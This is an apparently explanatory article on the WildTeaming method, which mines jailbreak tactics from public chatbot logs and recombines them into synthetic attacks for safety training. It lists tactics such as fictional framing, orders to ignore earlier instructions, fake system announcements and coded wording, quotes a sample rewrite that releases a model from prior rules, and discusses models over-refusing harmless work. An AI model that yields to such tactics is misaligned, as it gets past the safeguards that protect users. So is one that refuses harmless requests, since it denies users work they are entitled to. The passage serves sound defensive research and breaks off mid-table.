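# Building synthetic jailbreak training data from tactics found in real chat logs

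## Jailbreaks, safety training data and public chat logs

A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a chat model answers a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. A tactic is a single device used in a jailbreak, such as a fictional setting or a false professional pretext. Developers need many examples of jailbreaks to train their models to withstand them. One way to get these examples is to extract the tactics that users tried in real chatbot conversations and have a language model combine them into new attacks. The main public example of this approach is WildTeaming. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities published the method in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), together with WildJailbreak, a training set they built with it.

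### How a model learns to refuse, and where the lesson fails

Developers usually build a chat model in stages, which *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarises as three. They pre-train the model on a very large body of text, fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses, and may then adjust it using people's preferences between answers. After pre-training, they also teach the model to refuse by including harmful requests among the training prompts and pairing each with a response that declines. With enough such pairs, the model also declines similar requests that were not in the training set. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out.

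A vanilla query is a direct request, harmful or benign, with no tactic applied. Rewriting it with tactics produces an adversarial query. A model that has learned to refuse a vanilla query may still answer the adversarial version, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons for this in *Jailbroken*.

They call the first reason competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. A jailbreak can include an instruction that looks harmless in itself but that the model would have to disobey in order to refuse. The second reason is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that no safety example took, and respond as though the safety training did not apply.

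Wei and colleagues tested the idea on the leading models of early 2023, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 from the developers' own red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave to find its faults). When they reversed the instructions in one attack, which removed the conflict between objectives, GPT-4 no longer gave a harmful answer to any of those 32 prompts. Both models are long out of date, and so are the percentages. The explanation has lasted better, though *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats it as a hypothesis.

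Adding adversarial queries to the training set is the obvious remedy for jailbreaks caused by mismatched generalization, because it exposes the model to harmful requests in more forms. It's less clear that more examples would fix competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues trace to the training objective itself. Pairing an adversarial query with a refusal does at least indicate which objective should take priority.

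Variety seems to matter as much as quantity. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small open model against a constantly updated set of attacks from one automated method, GCG, which searches for text that makes a compliant answer more probable. GCG attacks then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most robust models tested. The protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, including two methods in which a language model writes the attack in ordinary prose. In their broader comparison of 18 attack methods and 33 models, no model withstood every attack. Robustness differed considerably between model families but hardly at all with model size within a family, which suggests that training data and procedure are the things worth changing.

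Outsiders have had little safety training data to study. According to *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, the leading laboratories kept theirs closed even when they released their models.

### Where adversarial examples come from

A developer can hire red-teamers to attack a particular model and look for a particular harm before release, while there is still time to fix what they find. This approach is hard to scale because more hours from the same people do not necessarily produce more ideas. Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, which mixes attacks with ordinary requests, contains 338,704 conversations from only 143 people.

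Language models can write as many attacks as a developer will pay for, starting from any harmful request. However, the tactics in these attacks come from the model or its operators' instructions, and *WILDTEAMING at Scale* criticizes such methods for having uncovered only a narrow range of jailbreaks. The paper proposes a rival method, so its criticism needs support from a direct comparison.

Unlike these two sources, logs of real users capture people pursuing their own aims, whom nobody had asked to break anything. But jailbreaks in these logs are rare and repetitive. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 1.5 million English user messages in one public log for phrases typical of jailbreaks. About 0.4% of messages matched, giving 6,403 hits but only 2,199 distinct texts, with a single well-known template accounting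 for 191. A search for familiar phrases will miss new jailbreaks, so the true count may be higher and the true variety greater. Zhao and colleagues found similar repetition in another log, where many jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The most common appeared 3,903 times, from just 211 users.

Collecting tactics is more useful than collecting whole prompts. Thousands of copies of one template add little to a training set, but researchers can combine the few tactics in that template in new ways.

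### LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat

WildTeaming takes its tactics from two public logs of about a million conversations each. Researchers at UC Berkeley and four other universities collected the first, LMSYS-Chat-1M, between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports one million conversations with 25 models, from 210,479 IP addresses. Visitors did not register, but they consented to the release of their conversations by accepting the terms of use. The researchers kept unsafe conversations in the dataset so that others could study them.

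Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model that the site offered by default, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo together account for about 1.5%. Zheng and colleagues describe Vicuna as having no safety-related training. In their test of 50 jailbreak conversations, it gave flagged answers to 66%, compared with 34% for GPT-4 and 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat. Users who wanted something harmful from Vicuna often had few refusals to get around, so a tactic that seemed to work on it may have had little effect.

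Researchers at Cornell, the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Southern California and the University of Washington built the WildChat dataset by putting two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. The public release contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. About 24% of the conversations were with GPT-4. Users needed no account, but they had to agree to the collection, use and sharing of their data, and then confirm in a separate window that it could be published.

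*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes LMSYS users as evaluating models and WildChat users as doing daily tasks, and finds that the LMSYS conversations are shorter and have more edge cases. According to *RAW* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps or user identifiers, while WildChat includes a time and a scrambled IP address for each conversation. Researchers can therefore tell roughly whether a hundred copies of a jailbreak came from a hundred people or from one person in WildChat, but not in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

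Neither log is a fair sample of chatbot users. Zheng and colleagues say that most of their visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their log overrepresents the IT community and the Reddit forums where people had shared the link. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from an ordinary commercial product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot ones; for programming the shares were 14.5% and 5.1%. WildChat users as a whole looked most like Copilot's heaviest users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) grants that WildChat is unrepresentative but calls it probably the best public dataset, which seems right but also shows how little data is public.

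For jailbreaks, the more serious gap in the logs is people who avoid being on record. Both sites told visitors that their conversations might be published. Someone planning a fraud or an attack had good reason to go elsewhere, for instance to a model running on their own computer, and the logs can't show how many people did. But Zhao and colleagues think that the lack of registration attracted people who wanted to say things they would not say under an account. The logs therefore probably overrepresent casual rule-breakers relative to careful ones.

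Users who broke the rules appear to have mostly wanted sexual content. OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic classifier of harmful text, flagged 54,427 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and about 62% of those were sexual. In WildChat, 88.5% of flagged user messages were sexual.

WildChat-4.8M, a newer and larger release, runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson found its later months inflated by templated prompts that look software-generated. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses WildChat-4.8M alongside ShareChat, which gathers conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude up to October 2025. ShareChat covers the commercial products that the older logs miss, but it contains only conversations that users had shared publicly, and few people are likely to publish a jailbreak they hope to use again.

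### HarmBench, attack success rate and over-refusal

To test whether an attack works, or whether training has made it less effective, researchers need a fixed list of harmful requests and a consistent way to judge the responses. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, provides both. It has 510 requests, 400 of them text only and the rest involving images, in seven areas that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. For most requests, the judge is a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to decide whether a response carries out the harmful request or clearly tries to. A malicious program with a bug still counts, because the test measures willingness, not skill. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that this judge agrees with human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does.

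The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attacks that draw the harmful answer. If an attacker model writes attacks *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for a request *y*, and *f* is the target model that receives them, then

ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

where *c* is the judge, giving 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers then average over requests. Take 200 harmful requests with one attack on each. If 30 attacks succeed, the ASR is 15%.

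If the same attacker gets ten tries at each request and needs only one to succeed, its expected ASR is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, assuming each try has an independent 15% chance. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the cruder scoring of earlier work, they could move the ASR by up to 30% just by changing how much text the target model produced. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike quantities. ASRs are comparable when the requests, the number of tries and the judge are the same. Otherwise it is best to read each on its own.

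A model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. *XSTest* (2023) is a hand-written test for over-refusal, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. If further safety training cut a model's ASR from 15% to 3% but raised the number of safe prompts it refused from 20 to 75, its over-refusal rate would rise from 8% to 30%, and many users would consider it a worse model. Something similar happened in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues asked several models to classify toxic messages for moderation. Llama-2-7B-chat refused nearly every time and scored zero on the task. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may have become too easy for recent models, so a low over-refusal rate on it is weaker evidence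 than it used to be.

Another limit of HarmBench is that Mazeika and colleagues wrote its requests themselves, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. Its seven areas leave out sexual content, which made up most of what the moderation tool flagged in both logs. A low ASR on HarmBench is a good result on those requests, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against the real attack distribution, meaning the requests, tactics, wording and number of turns that actual adversaries use, and how often they use each.

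WildTeaming takes its tactics from people, but a language model writes the attacks, and random sampling decides which tactics appear together. This leaves open how closely the attacks resemble those of real adversaries.

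## Extracting tactics from chat logs

WildTeaming's first stage turns the two logs into a tactic pool, a collection of tactics that the second stage uses to compose attacks. The researchers first filtered the logs for prompts likely to contain a jailbreak. They then used GPT-4 to name the tactics in each prompt, and merged duplicates by automatically comparing the tactics' definitions. Each step loses or distorts some information, and these errors carry over into the attacks.

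### Selecting the prompts

The researchers began with single-turn conversations (one user message and one response) in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged at least one of the two messages. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* explains that the tool sometimes misses subtly worded harmful prompts, and people who write jailbreaks often use subtle wording on purpose. If such a prompt works on the chatbot, the tool will probably flag the harmful answer even when it misses the prompt. If the tool misses the prompt and the chatbot refuses, neither message is flagged and the search skips the conversation. The search therefore finds failed attempts mainly when their wording is crude.

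*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists sexual content, hate speech, harassment, violence and self-harm among the tool's categories. A disguised request for malware or a fraudulent letter fits none of these well, so the tool probably catches fewer of these requests. Sexual content already dominated the flagged messages in both logs, and at least three of the 20 largest clusters in the finished pool are ways of getting explicit text. A fictional setting is useful for other requests too, but having the model play a sexual character does little to help someone get malware.

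Keeping only single-turn conversations removes every attack that develops over several messages, including gradual escalation and persistence after a refusal. Experts found examples of such attacks using JailbreakHunter, a visual search tool that Jin and colleagues built for finding jailbreaks in the same two logs. One expert looked at 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and noticed a group of 28, of which 25 had drawn flagged answers. In the one the expert read closely, the user set up a fictional scenario in the second message. The moderation tool flagged the model's answers only from the sixth turn, when the user's own message looked harmless. Another expert searched WildChat for conversations in which the model first refused and later gave a harmful answer, and got 503 matches. In one of them, the user had simply sent the same prompt again.

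A flag also shows only that a conversation contains harmful text, not that the user disguised a request. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pools 2.2 million conversations, including those in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak when the user's text and the assistant's text are both toxic. That rule includes conversations in which a user openly asks a model with no safety training for abusive text and gets it.

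WildTeaming uses a second filter to remove such cases. The researchers sent the flagged prompts to Tulu2-7B, a small open model with light safety training, and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard, to judge the answers. They kept the prompts that drew harmful answers. They seem to have reasoned that Tulu2-7B would refuse a plainly worded harmful request, so a prompt that succeeds must disguise its request somehow.

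However, the filter makes errors in both directions. When the researchers trained a model of the same size on Tulu 2's original data, it carried out 20.8% of the plainly worded HarmBench requests, so a fair number of undisguised prompts probably got through. Tulu2-7B gave harmful answers to only 63.5% of the synthetic attacks in WildJailbreak's test set. If real jailbreaks succeed at about the same rate, the filter discards more than a third of them, and it discards some kinds more than others. For example, a small model may be unable to decode a request hidden in a cipher and reply with nonsense, so the filter removes the prompt even if it worked on GPT-4.

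This left 16,854 prompts, which the paper's text rounds to 16,850. Of these, 7,873 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M (less than 1% of its conversations) and 8,981 from WildChat. The paper doesn't mention removing duplicates, so a popular template may appear many times.

### Naming and merging the tactics

The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and wrote down 35 seed tactics with definitions (the published list has 34). For each of the 16,854 prompts, they then asked GPT-4 to recover the vanilla query behind it. They also asked GPT-4 to compare the two versions and list every tactic the user had added, using names from the seed list where they fitted and new names where they did not. GPT-4 quoted the relevant excerpt for each tactic, gave a reason for the label, and wrote a definition if the tactic was new.

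GPT-4 received one worked example with every prompt, a request for threatening emails presented as help for research on hate speech. The example is labeled with five tactics. Three come from the existing list: an everyday context, sample emails to imitate and a worthy purpose. The two new ones are giving the model the role of a research assistant and assuring it that the answer would meet its ethical guidelines. The research pretext therefore counts as two tactics, a purpose and a role, though many readers would see only one. GPT-4 was also instructed to be exhaustive, which encourages the same fine splitting, but it was instructed not to invent irrelevant tactics and to coin a name only when the list had nothing similar. The paper describes no check of GPT-4's labels against human ones.

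The instructions present every prompt as a disguised version of a plain request, even when it isn't one. For a different purpose, the researchers also extracted tactics from public safety training sets, including 500 prompts from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, which *WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes as focused mainly on vanilla harmful queries. GPT-4 found an average of 1.82 tactics per prompt in that set, compared with 6.26 in the chat logs. If plain requests yield nearly two tactics each, some of the tactics found in the logs are probably features that any request might have.

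The seed list includes asking politely, asking for output step by step, and adding instructions unrelated to the harm (its example is a request for a very long story with a lot of dialogue). People also make harmless requests in all these ways. Another entry, asking for something harmful but rare, is a kind of request, not a tactic. The largest cluster in the finished pool is "specific detailed instructions", which would describe most careful prompts.

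The mining stage omits two tests that could help separate tactics that make a jailbreak work from ordinary habits of prompt writing. Researchers could run the extraction on harmless prompts from the same logs and discard any tactic that was just as common there. They could also delete one tactic from a successful prompt and send the prompt again to see whether the tactic had made any difference.

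The last step merges duplicates. GPT-4 often gave very different names to the same tactic, so the researchers compared definitions instead. They used an embedding model, Nomic Embed, which converts a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

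sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers clustered the definitions with a threshold of 0.75, but the paper doesn't name the similarity measure or the clustering algorithm.

Any threshold will leave some duplicates in separate clusters and merge some tactics that differ, and the published clusters include both errors. For instance, "fictional justifications" and the creation of an alternate universe without real-world constraints are separate clusters, and coded language also has two. All four are among the 20 largest, so near-duplicates are probably common among the thousands of smaller ones. The cluster for playing a rule-breaking character also contains threats to the model's existence, which is a different tactic. A lower threshold would merge more of the duplicates,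 but also more of the tactics that differ. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on the threshold, and the paper gives no count for any other threshold.

### What the pool contains

The mining stage produced 105,438 tactic mentions, which the clustering reduced to 5,688 clusters.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | Both logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompts | 7,873 | 8,981 | 16,854 |
| Tactic mentions | 43,220 | 62,218 | 105,438 |
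| Tactics per prompt | 5.49 | 6.93 | 6.26 |
| Clusters | 2,526 | 3,903 | 5,688 |

WildChat users used more tactics per prompt than LMSYS users. This may be because WildChat users were all talking to OpenAI models, which were harder to jailbreak than Vicuna, the default model on the LMSYS site.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* also lists the 15 most common tactics with their percentages. The tactics fall into roughly five families, but the grouping and the sums below are not the paper's.

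| Family | Tactics and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| Fiction and character | Fictitious scenario (15.5%), assigned personality (8.8%), objectified character (4.1%) | 28.4% |
| Distraction | Irrelevant details (7.0%), style constraints (2.6%), nested requests (2.5%), irrelevant instructions (2.5%) | 14.6% |
| Commands | Enforced compliance (8.2%), enforced rule-breaking (3.7%), orders to ignore earlier instructions (1.7%) | 13.6% |
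| Shaping the answer | A supplied opening sentence (8.0%), an output template (2.4%), another text form such as a script or data file (1.7%) | 12.1% |
| Softened or coded wording | Pseudonyms and codes (4.3%), gentler expressions (4.2%) | 8.5% |

Fiction makes a harmful text look acceptable to write. Commands and supplied openings come close to fitting Wei and colleagues' explanation of competing objectives. Codes and unusual text forms fit their other explanation, mismatched generalization.

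GPT-4 also found tactics that were not on the seed list. According to the paper, nobody had systematically documented some of these before, such as opening with a content warning, assigning blame for a refusal in advance, or treating the harm as a joke. Other additions are a fake system announcement, an invented hierarchy in which the user outranks the model, a false professional pretext, and a claim that the people affected have consented. These additions are the best argument for mining, because they are recognisable tactics that the researchers had not listed after reading 200 prompts.

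The length of the tail of rare tactics depends on how finely the tactics are divided. The 15 tactics in the table add up to 77.2%, leaving little for the rest. But in the paper's second breakdown, by cluster, the 20 largest clusters add up to only about 26%, which the researchers take as a sign of diversity. Fictional scenarios make up 15.5% of the first breakdown, while "fictional justifications" make up 5.3% of the second. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the first list presumably uses broader groups. If the second set of percentages refers to all tactic mentions, the other 5,668 clusters average about 14 mentions each. On this evidence, the pool could well consist of a few dozen familiar ideas in thousands of variants, along with some new ones.

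The frequencies are less reliable than the list of tactics. One of the 20 largest clusters is "bypassing by miniaturization", an odd tactic with around 630 mentions, or 0.6% of the total. Hundreds of people may have thought of it, or a few may have pasted the same prompt repeatedly.

The researchers also looked at which tactics appear together. They found that tactics from smaller clusters often accompany a few dominant ones, including fictional justifications, specific detailed instructions, sexual character assignment and stories about a competition that make the content seem normal. This would happen even if users picked tactics independently. Specific detailed instructions have 5.9% of the mentions, or about 6,200. If no prompt counts twice, they appear in about 37% of prompts, so a rare tactic would accompany them more than a third of the time by chance. To find real pairings, one would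 divide the observed rate of each pair by the rate expected from chance:

lift(*A*, *B*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) / (*P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*))

A value well above 1 would mean that users combine the two tactics on purpose, or that a popular template contains both. The paper doesn't report this value, so its finding is better evidence of which tactics are common than of how people combine them.

### Estimating what the logs missed

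The overlap between the two logs gives a rough idea of how many tactics appear in neither. Ecologists count animals the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake. Here the clusters are the fish and the logs are the two catches. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* does not make this estimate, but the arithmetic below uses its published counts.

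LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, but together they yielded only 5,688. The number in both is therefore

2,526 + 3,903 − 5,688 = 741

These 741 are 19% of the WildChat clusters. If LMSYS-Chat-1M caught 19% of all tactics too, the total is

*N* ≈ (2,526 × 3,903) / 741 ≈ 13,300

On this estimate the pool holds about 43% of the tactics, and some 7,600 are missing.

This estimate is doubtful because the method requires recognising when the same tactic appears in both logs, and GPT-4 and the clustering may have put the same tactic into different clusters. Suppose that 500 of the clusters found only in LMSYS-Chat-1M are rewordings of 500 found only in WildChat. The true overlap would then be 1,241, and the estimate would drop to about 7,900. The overlap also depends on the researchers having clustered both logs together, which the paper does not state explicitly.

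The method also assumes that every tactic is equally likely to appear in a log. Some are far more popular than others, which makes the estimate too low. For example, there might be 500 popular tactics that are certain to appear in both logs and 20,000 rare ones that each have an independent 10% chance of appearing in each log. Each log would then contain about 2,500 tactics, and about 700 would be in both (the 500 popular ones and 200 of the rare ones). The formula would give about 8,900, less than half of the true 20,500. This error is in the opposite direction from the one caused by duplicate clusters, which make the estimate too high.

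The two samples are also not independent. Users of both sites copied prompts from the same places online, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Other differences reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. The sites attracted different people and offered different models, and WildChat collected for longer, so the latest tactics could appear only in its log. Because both logs went through the same filters, even a perfect estimate would cover only tactics that can appear in a single message, be flagged and work on Tulu2-7B.

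Nobody knows how large these errors are, so the 13,300 figure is unreliable. The overlap between the two logs is more informative. Only 29% of the LMSYS clusters and 19% of the WildChat clusters appeared in the other log, so mining a third log would very likely add thousands more. Someone would have to read them to find out how many were new ideas rather than new wordings of old ones.

### Other ways to study user jailbreaks

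Most other researchers have collected whole prompts, often from places where people share them. According to Jin and colleagues, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used simple rules to extract jailbreak prompts from open forums such as Reddit and Discord, then identified the main types with a method for detecting communities in a network. People probably share the prompts that worked for them, so the collection should contain fewer failures than a raw log. But it will miss the jailbreaks that people keep to themselves, which is the reason Jin and colleagues give for searching logs instead.

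WildTeaming's researchers also ran their extraction on 666 of these forum prompts and found 4,378 tactic mentions in 510 clusters. The forum prompts average 6.57 tactics each, slightly more than the logs. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* says that the logs contain the richest set of unique tactics, which is true of the totals, but the logs supplied 25 times as many prompts. The forum collection has more clusters per prompt (0.77 against 0.34), though this measure favors smaller collections because later prompts tend to repeat the tactics of earlier ones. Counting the clusters in 666 prompts drawn at random from the logs would show which source is more varied at equal size. More prompts don't always yield more clusters, since 1,400 templates from TrustLLM, a benchmark of model trustworthiness, gave only 280.

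JailbreakHunter searches the same logs as WildTeaming but relies on a person to identify jailbreaks. The analyst starts with a map that places similar conversations close together, picks a suspicious group, reads a conversation and compares individual messages with the 666 known prompts. Because the analyst sees each prompt in the context of its conversation, the tool can find attacks spread over several turns. It's slower than WildTeaming, and it doesn't break prompts into parts that could go into new attacks. All nine experts who tested it found jailbreaks, and eight agreed that it made them easy to find. One expert identified a type of prompt missing from the 666, then found through an internet search that an earlier paper on LMSYS-Chat-1M had described it. Jin and colleagues warn that moderation flags, which their analysts also used to narrow the search, miss some subtler jailbreaks.

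*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorts existing jailbreak prompts by strategy and studies how 92 people with different backgrounds create them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) classifies techniques, which are closer to WildTeaming's unit. Its researchers refined their classification with the results of a red-teaming challenge and used it to label multi-turn Italian dialogues. These dialogues keep the order of moves, which WildTeaming's single-turn filter removes, but the participants attacked the model because they were asked to.

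*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reuses WildTeaming's extraction instructions and also collects tactics in a reusable pool. But it extracts them from WildJailbreak, whose adversarial prompts are synthetic, so it recovers tactics that a language model had written into an attack. Any tactic that WildTeaming missed in the logs is probably missing from this pool too, unless the attacker model happened to add it, and a tactic added that way was not mined from the logs.

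## Composing new attacks from sampled tactics

The tactic pool contains only ways of disguising a request, so WildTeaming's second stage uses them to build attacks. A program draws a few tactics at random, and an attacker model rewrites a vanilla query to include them. Two classifiers then remove rewrites that have drifted from the query or lost their harmful intent. The attacks depend heavily on how the attacker model applies each tactic, and it sometimes leaves one out.

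### From a plain request to a rewritten one

The attacker model receives the vanilla query together with the name and definition of each sampled tactic, and sometimes a short example of its use. It then writes one new prompt. In the notation of *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, with *P* for the query, *T* for the whole pool and *M* for the attacker model, attempt number *i* has two steps:

*Tⁱ* = {*t*₁, …, *tₙ*} ~ *T*

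*APⁱ* ~ *M*( · | *P*; *Tⁱ*)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The first line draws a set of *n* tactics from the pool. The second draws an adversarial prompt, *APⁱ*, from the texts the attacker model might write given that query and those tactics. Because this second draw is also random, the same tactics can produce different attacks on different attempts.

The main attacker model was Mixtral-8×7B, an open model from Mistral AI. The researchers also used GPT-4 to build WildJailbreak, because the two models write differently even when given the same tactics. Neither is shown the target model's responses, so the same WildTeaming attack can be tried on any target. In PAIR, a rival method, the attacker is shown those responses and revises each attack after a failure.

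One published example starts from a harmless question about why left-handed people might face discrimination in some fields. Few models would refuse this question if it were asked plainly. The rewrite first presents sorting people by their dominant hand as normal in certain circles. It then tells the model that it is separate from an earlier AI system and need not follow that system's rules. It also uses nicknames for left-handed people and for discrimination, and asks the question only at the end. The paper doesn't list the tactics used in this example, but the text seems to combine normalization, a release from earlier rules and coded language. The researchers wanted harmless prompts like this one that look like jailbreaks, to counter over-refusal.

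For the harmful queries in WildJailbreak, the researchers sampled two to seven tactics at a time from the 500 most frequent clusters, leaving out the other 5,188 (91% of the pool). This probably removed many odd labels that GPT-4 had produced once or twice, but also the rare tactics that a hand-written list would miss.

Even 500 clusters allow about 2.6 billion sets of four tactics for each query. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate that combining one query with two tactics from the released data gives over 8 trillion possible instructions, though they count each pair of tactics twice. These figures overstate the variety because the pool has many near-duplicates.

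Zymet and colleagues object that random sampling ignores which combinations have already worked. They instead use a small neural network that learns from each result and picks the next combination. They report that the resulting attacks succeed more often and are more varied than those composed at random. A developer attacking one model has good reason to prefer this method. Random sampling is simpler and needs no target model, so it suits a public dataset meant for many models.

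Random sampling also ignores whether tactics belong together. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likewise treats a jailbreak as a combination of techniques, but gives them different roles. A core strategy carries the harmful request and can work as an attack on its own, while a follow-up is a message sent after the model has replied. WildTeaming draws all its tactics from a single pool and writes a single message. One sample may contain three competing fictional settings, and another may contain only minor touches such as a polite tone and a style constraint. The attacker model has to write a coherent message from either sample, so its instructions let it skip conflicting tactics and add its own.

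### Removing failed rewrites

A rewrite can fail by asking for something else, or by hiding the harmful request so well that it is no longer harmful. The paper's sample attacks include both failures. In one, a request for false claims that vaccines cause autism became a request about vaccines and gender. In another, a request for a script that corrupts a computer's hard drive became a request for one that does no permanent damage. Both presumably passed the filters, since the paper presents them as finished attacks.

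The filter for off-topic rewrites is a natural language inference model, a classifier that compares two texts. Given one text as a premise, it estimates the probability that the other is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral). WildTeaming uses the rewrite as the premise and the vanilla query as the other text, and keeps the rewrite if

*P*(entailment) + *P*(neutral) ≥ 0.9

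The three probabilities add up to 1, so the rule removes a rewrite only when the model gives contradiction a probability above 0.1. This is a strange test for staying on topic, because a request for a bread recipe doesn't contradict a request for malware. A model that applied the labels strictly would call the pair neutral and let the recipe through. Inference models also learn mostly from statements, and a request is neither true nor false. The filter may work better in practice than its definition suggests, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy.

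To detect lost intent, the researchers trained a harmfulness classifier, because existing ones, including Llama Guard, made systematic errors on their data. They had used Llama Guard in the mining stage, but to judge answers rather than prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 8,786 harmful and 7,486 benign prompts, which came from WildChat, several public safety datasets, the *Do Anything Now* collection, and rewrites by Mixtral and GPT-4. GPT-4 labeled each prompt four times under different instructions, and the researchers kept only prompts with four matching labels. They then added about 1,300 harmful prompts that GPT-4 had written to cover more kinds of risk.

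To test the classifier, they paid crowdworkers to label prompts and kept the 3,091 on which at least two workers agreed. The classifier matched the human label on 90% of the vanilla prompts and 81% of the adversarial ones. Both the training set and the test set leave out prompts on which the labelers disagreed, so the classifier is probably less accurate on borderline cases. Many rewrites are borderline because the attacker model is meant to make a harmful request look harmless.

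The effect of a 19% error rate on the data depends on how many rewrites have lost their harmful intent before filtering. The paper doesn't report that number or separate the two kinds of error, so the following figures assume that the classifier misjudges 19% of harmful rewrites and 19% of harmless ones.

| Out of 1,000 rewrites | If 800 are still harmful | If 500 are still harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
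| Harmful rewrites kept | 648 | 405 |
| Harmful rewrites lost | 152 | 95 |
| Harmless rewrites kept by mistake | 38 | 95 |
| Harmless share of what remains | 5.5% | 19% |

WildJailbreak's training set has 82,728 adversarial queries labeled harmful. On these assumptions, between about 4,600 and 15,700 of them would be harmless. The dataset pairs each query with a refusal, so a model trained on the mislabeled ones learns to refuse harmless requests.

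For the harmless adversarial queries, the researchers used the same classifier to keep only the rewrites it classified as low-risk. If it misses a harmful rewrite, that request ends up among the prompts a model learns to answer. Such mistakes should be rarer than mistakes on the harmful queries, since these rewrites start from harmless queries, but each one does more damage to safety.

A classifier given only the prompt is also more likely to miss a well-disguised request than a crude one, so the harmful rewrites it discards are probably subtler than those it keeps. This bias adds to a similar one from the moderation tool in the mining stage.

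In the attack experiments, when a rewrite fails either filter, the program starts over with a newly sampled set of tactics. The tactics in the surviving attacks are therefore not quite a random sample. Tactics that tend to obscure a request, such as coded language, may fail more often and end up underrepresented.

### Measuring variety

An ordinary attack success rate gives full credit for one successful attack per request, even if every later success is a copy of it. Training data needs many different attacks, so the researchers devised a measure that rewards finding several. They give the attacker model 30 tries at each request and count its distinct successes. Two attacks are distinct if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. If *Sᵢ* is the share of requests for which it finds at least *i* distinct successes, the measure is

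*D* = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + *S*₃ + *S*₄ + *S*₅) / 5

*D* is the average score across requests, where each request gets 0.2 points for every distinct successful attack, up to five attacks. If an attacker finds seven distinct successful attacks for one request and two for another, the scores are 1 and 0.4, and *D* is 70%. The HarmBench classifier determines whether each attack succeeded.

*D* measures variety of text rather than variety of tactics. It may count two attacks with the same tactics as distinct because one is set in a hospital and the other on a spaceship, or count attacks with different tactics as the same because they share a topic and many words. A slight change in the threshold would also change whether many pairs count as distinct, because the average similarity among the first five successful attacks on a request was between 0.735 and 0.764 in the experiments with randomly chosen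 tactics.

### How many tactics, and whether filtering helps

The researchers chose their settings by attacking the 2023 model Vicuna-7B with the 41 standard requests in HarmBench's validation set. They varied the number of randomly chosen tactics from one to six, with both filters on. *D* counts at most five distinct attacks per request, so its maximum is 205, and every published percentage matches a whole number out of 205. The third column below gives those whole numbers, which the paper doesn't list.

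| Tactics sampled | *D* | Distinct attacks counted (of 205) | Average tries needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 65.4% | 134 | 11.89 |
| 2 | 74.6% | 153 | 10.73 |
| 3 | 77.1% | 158 | 9.92 |
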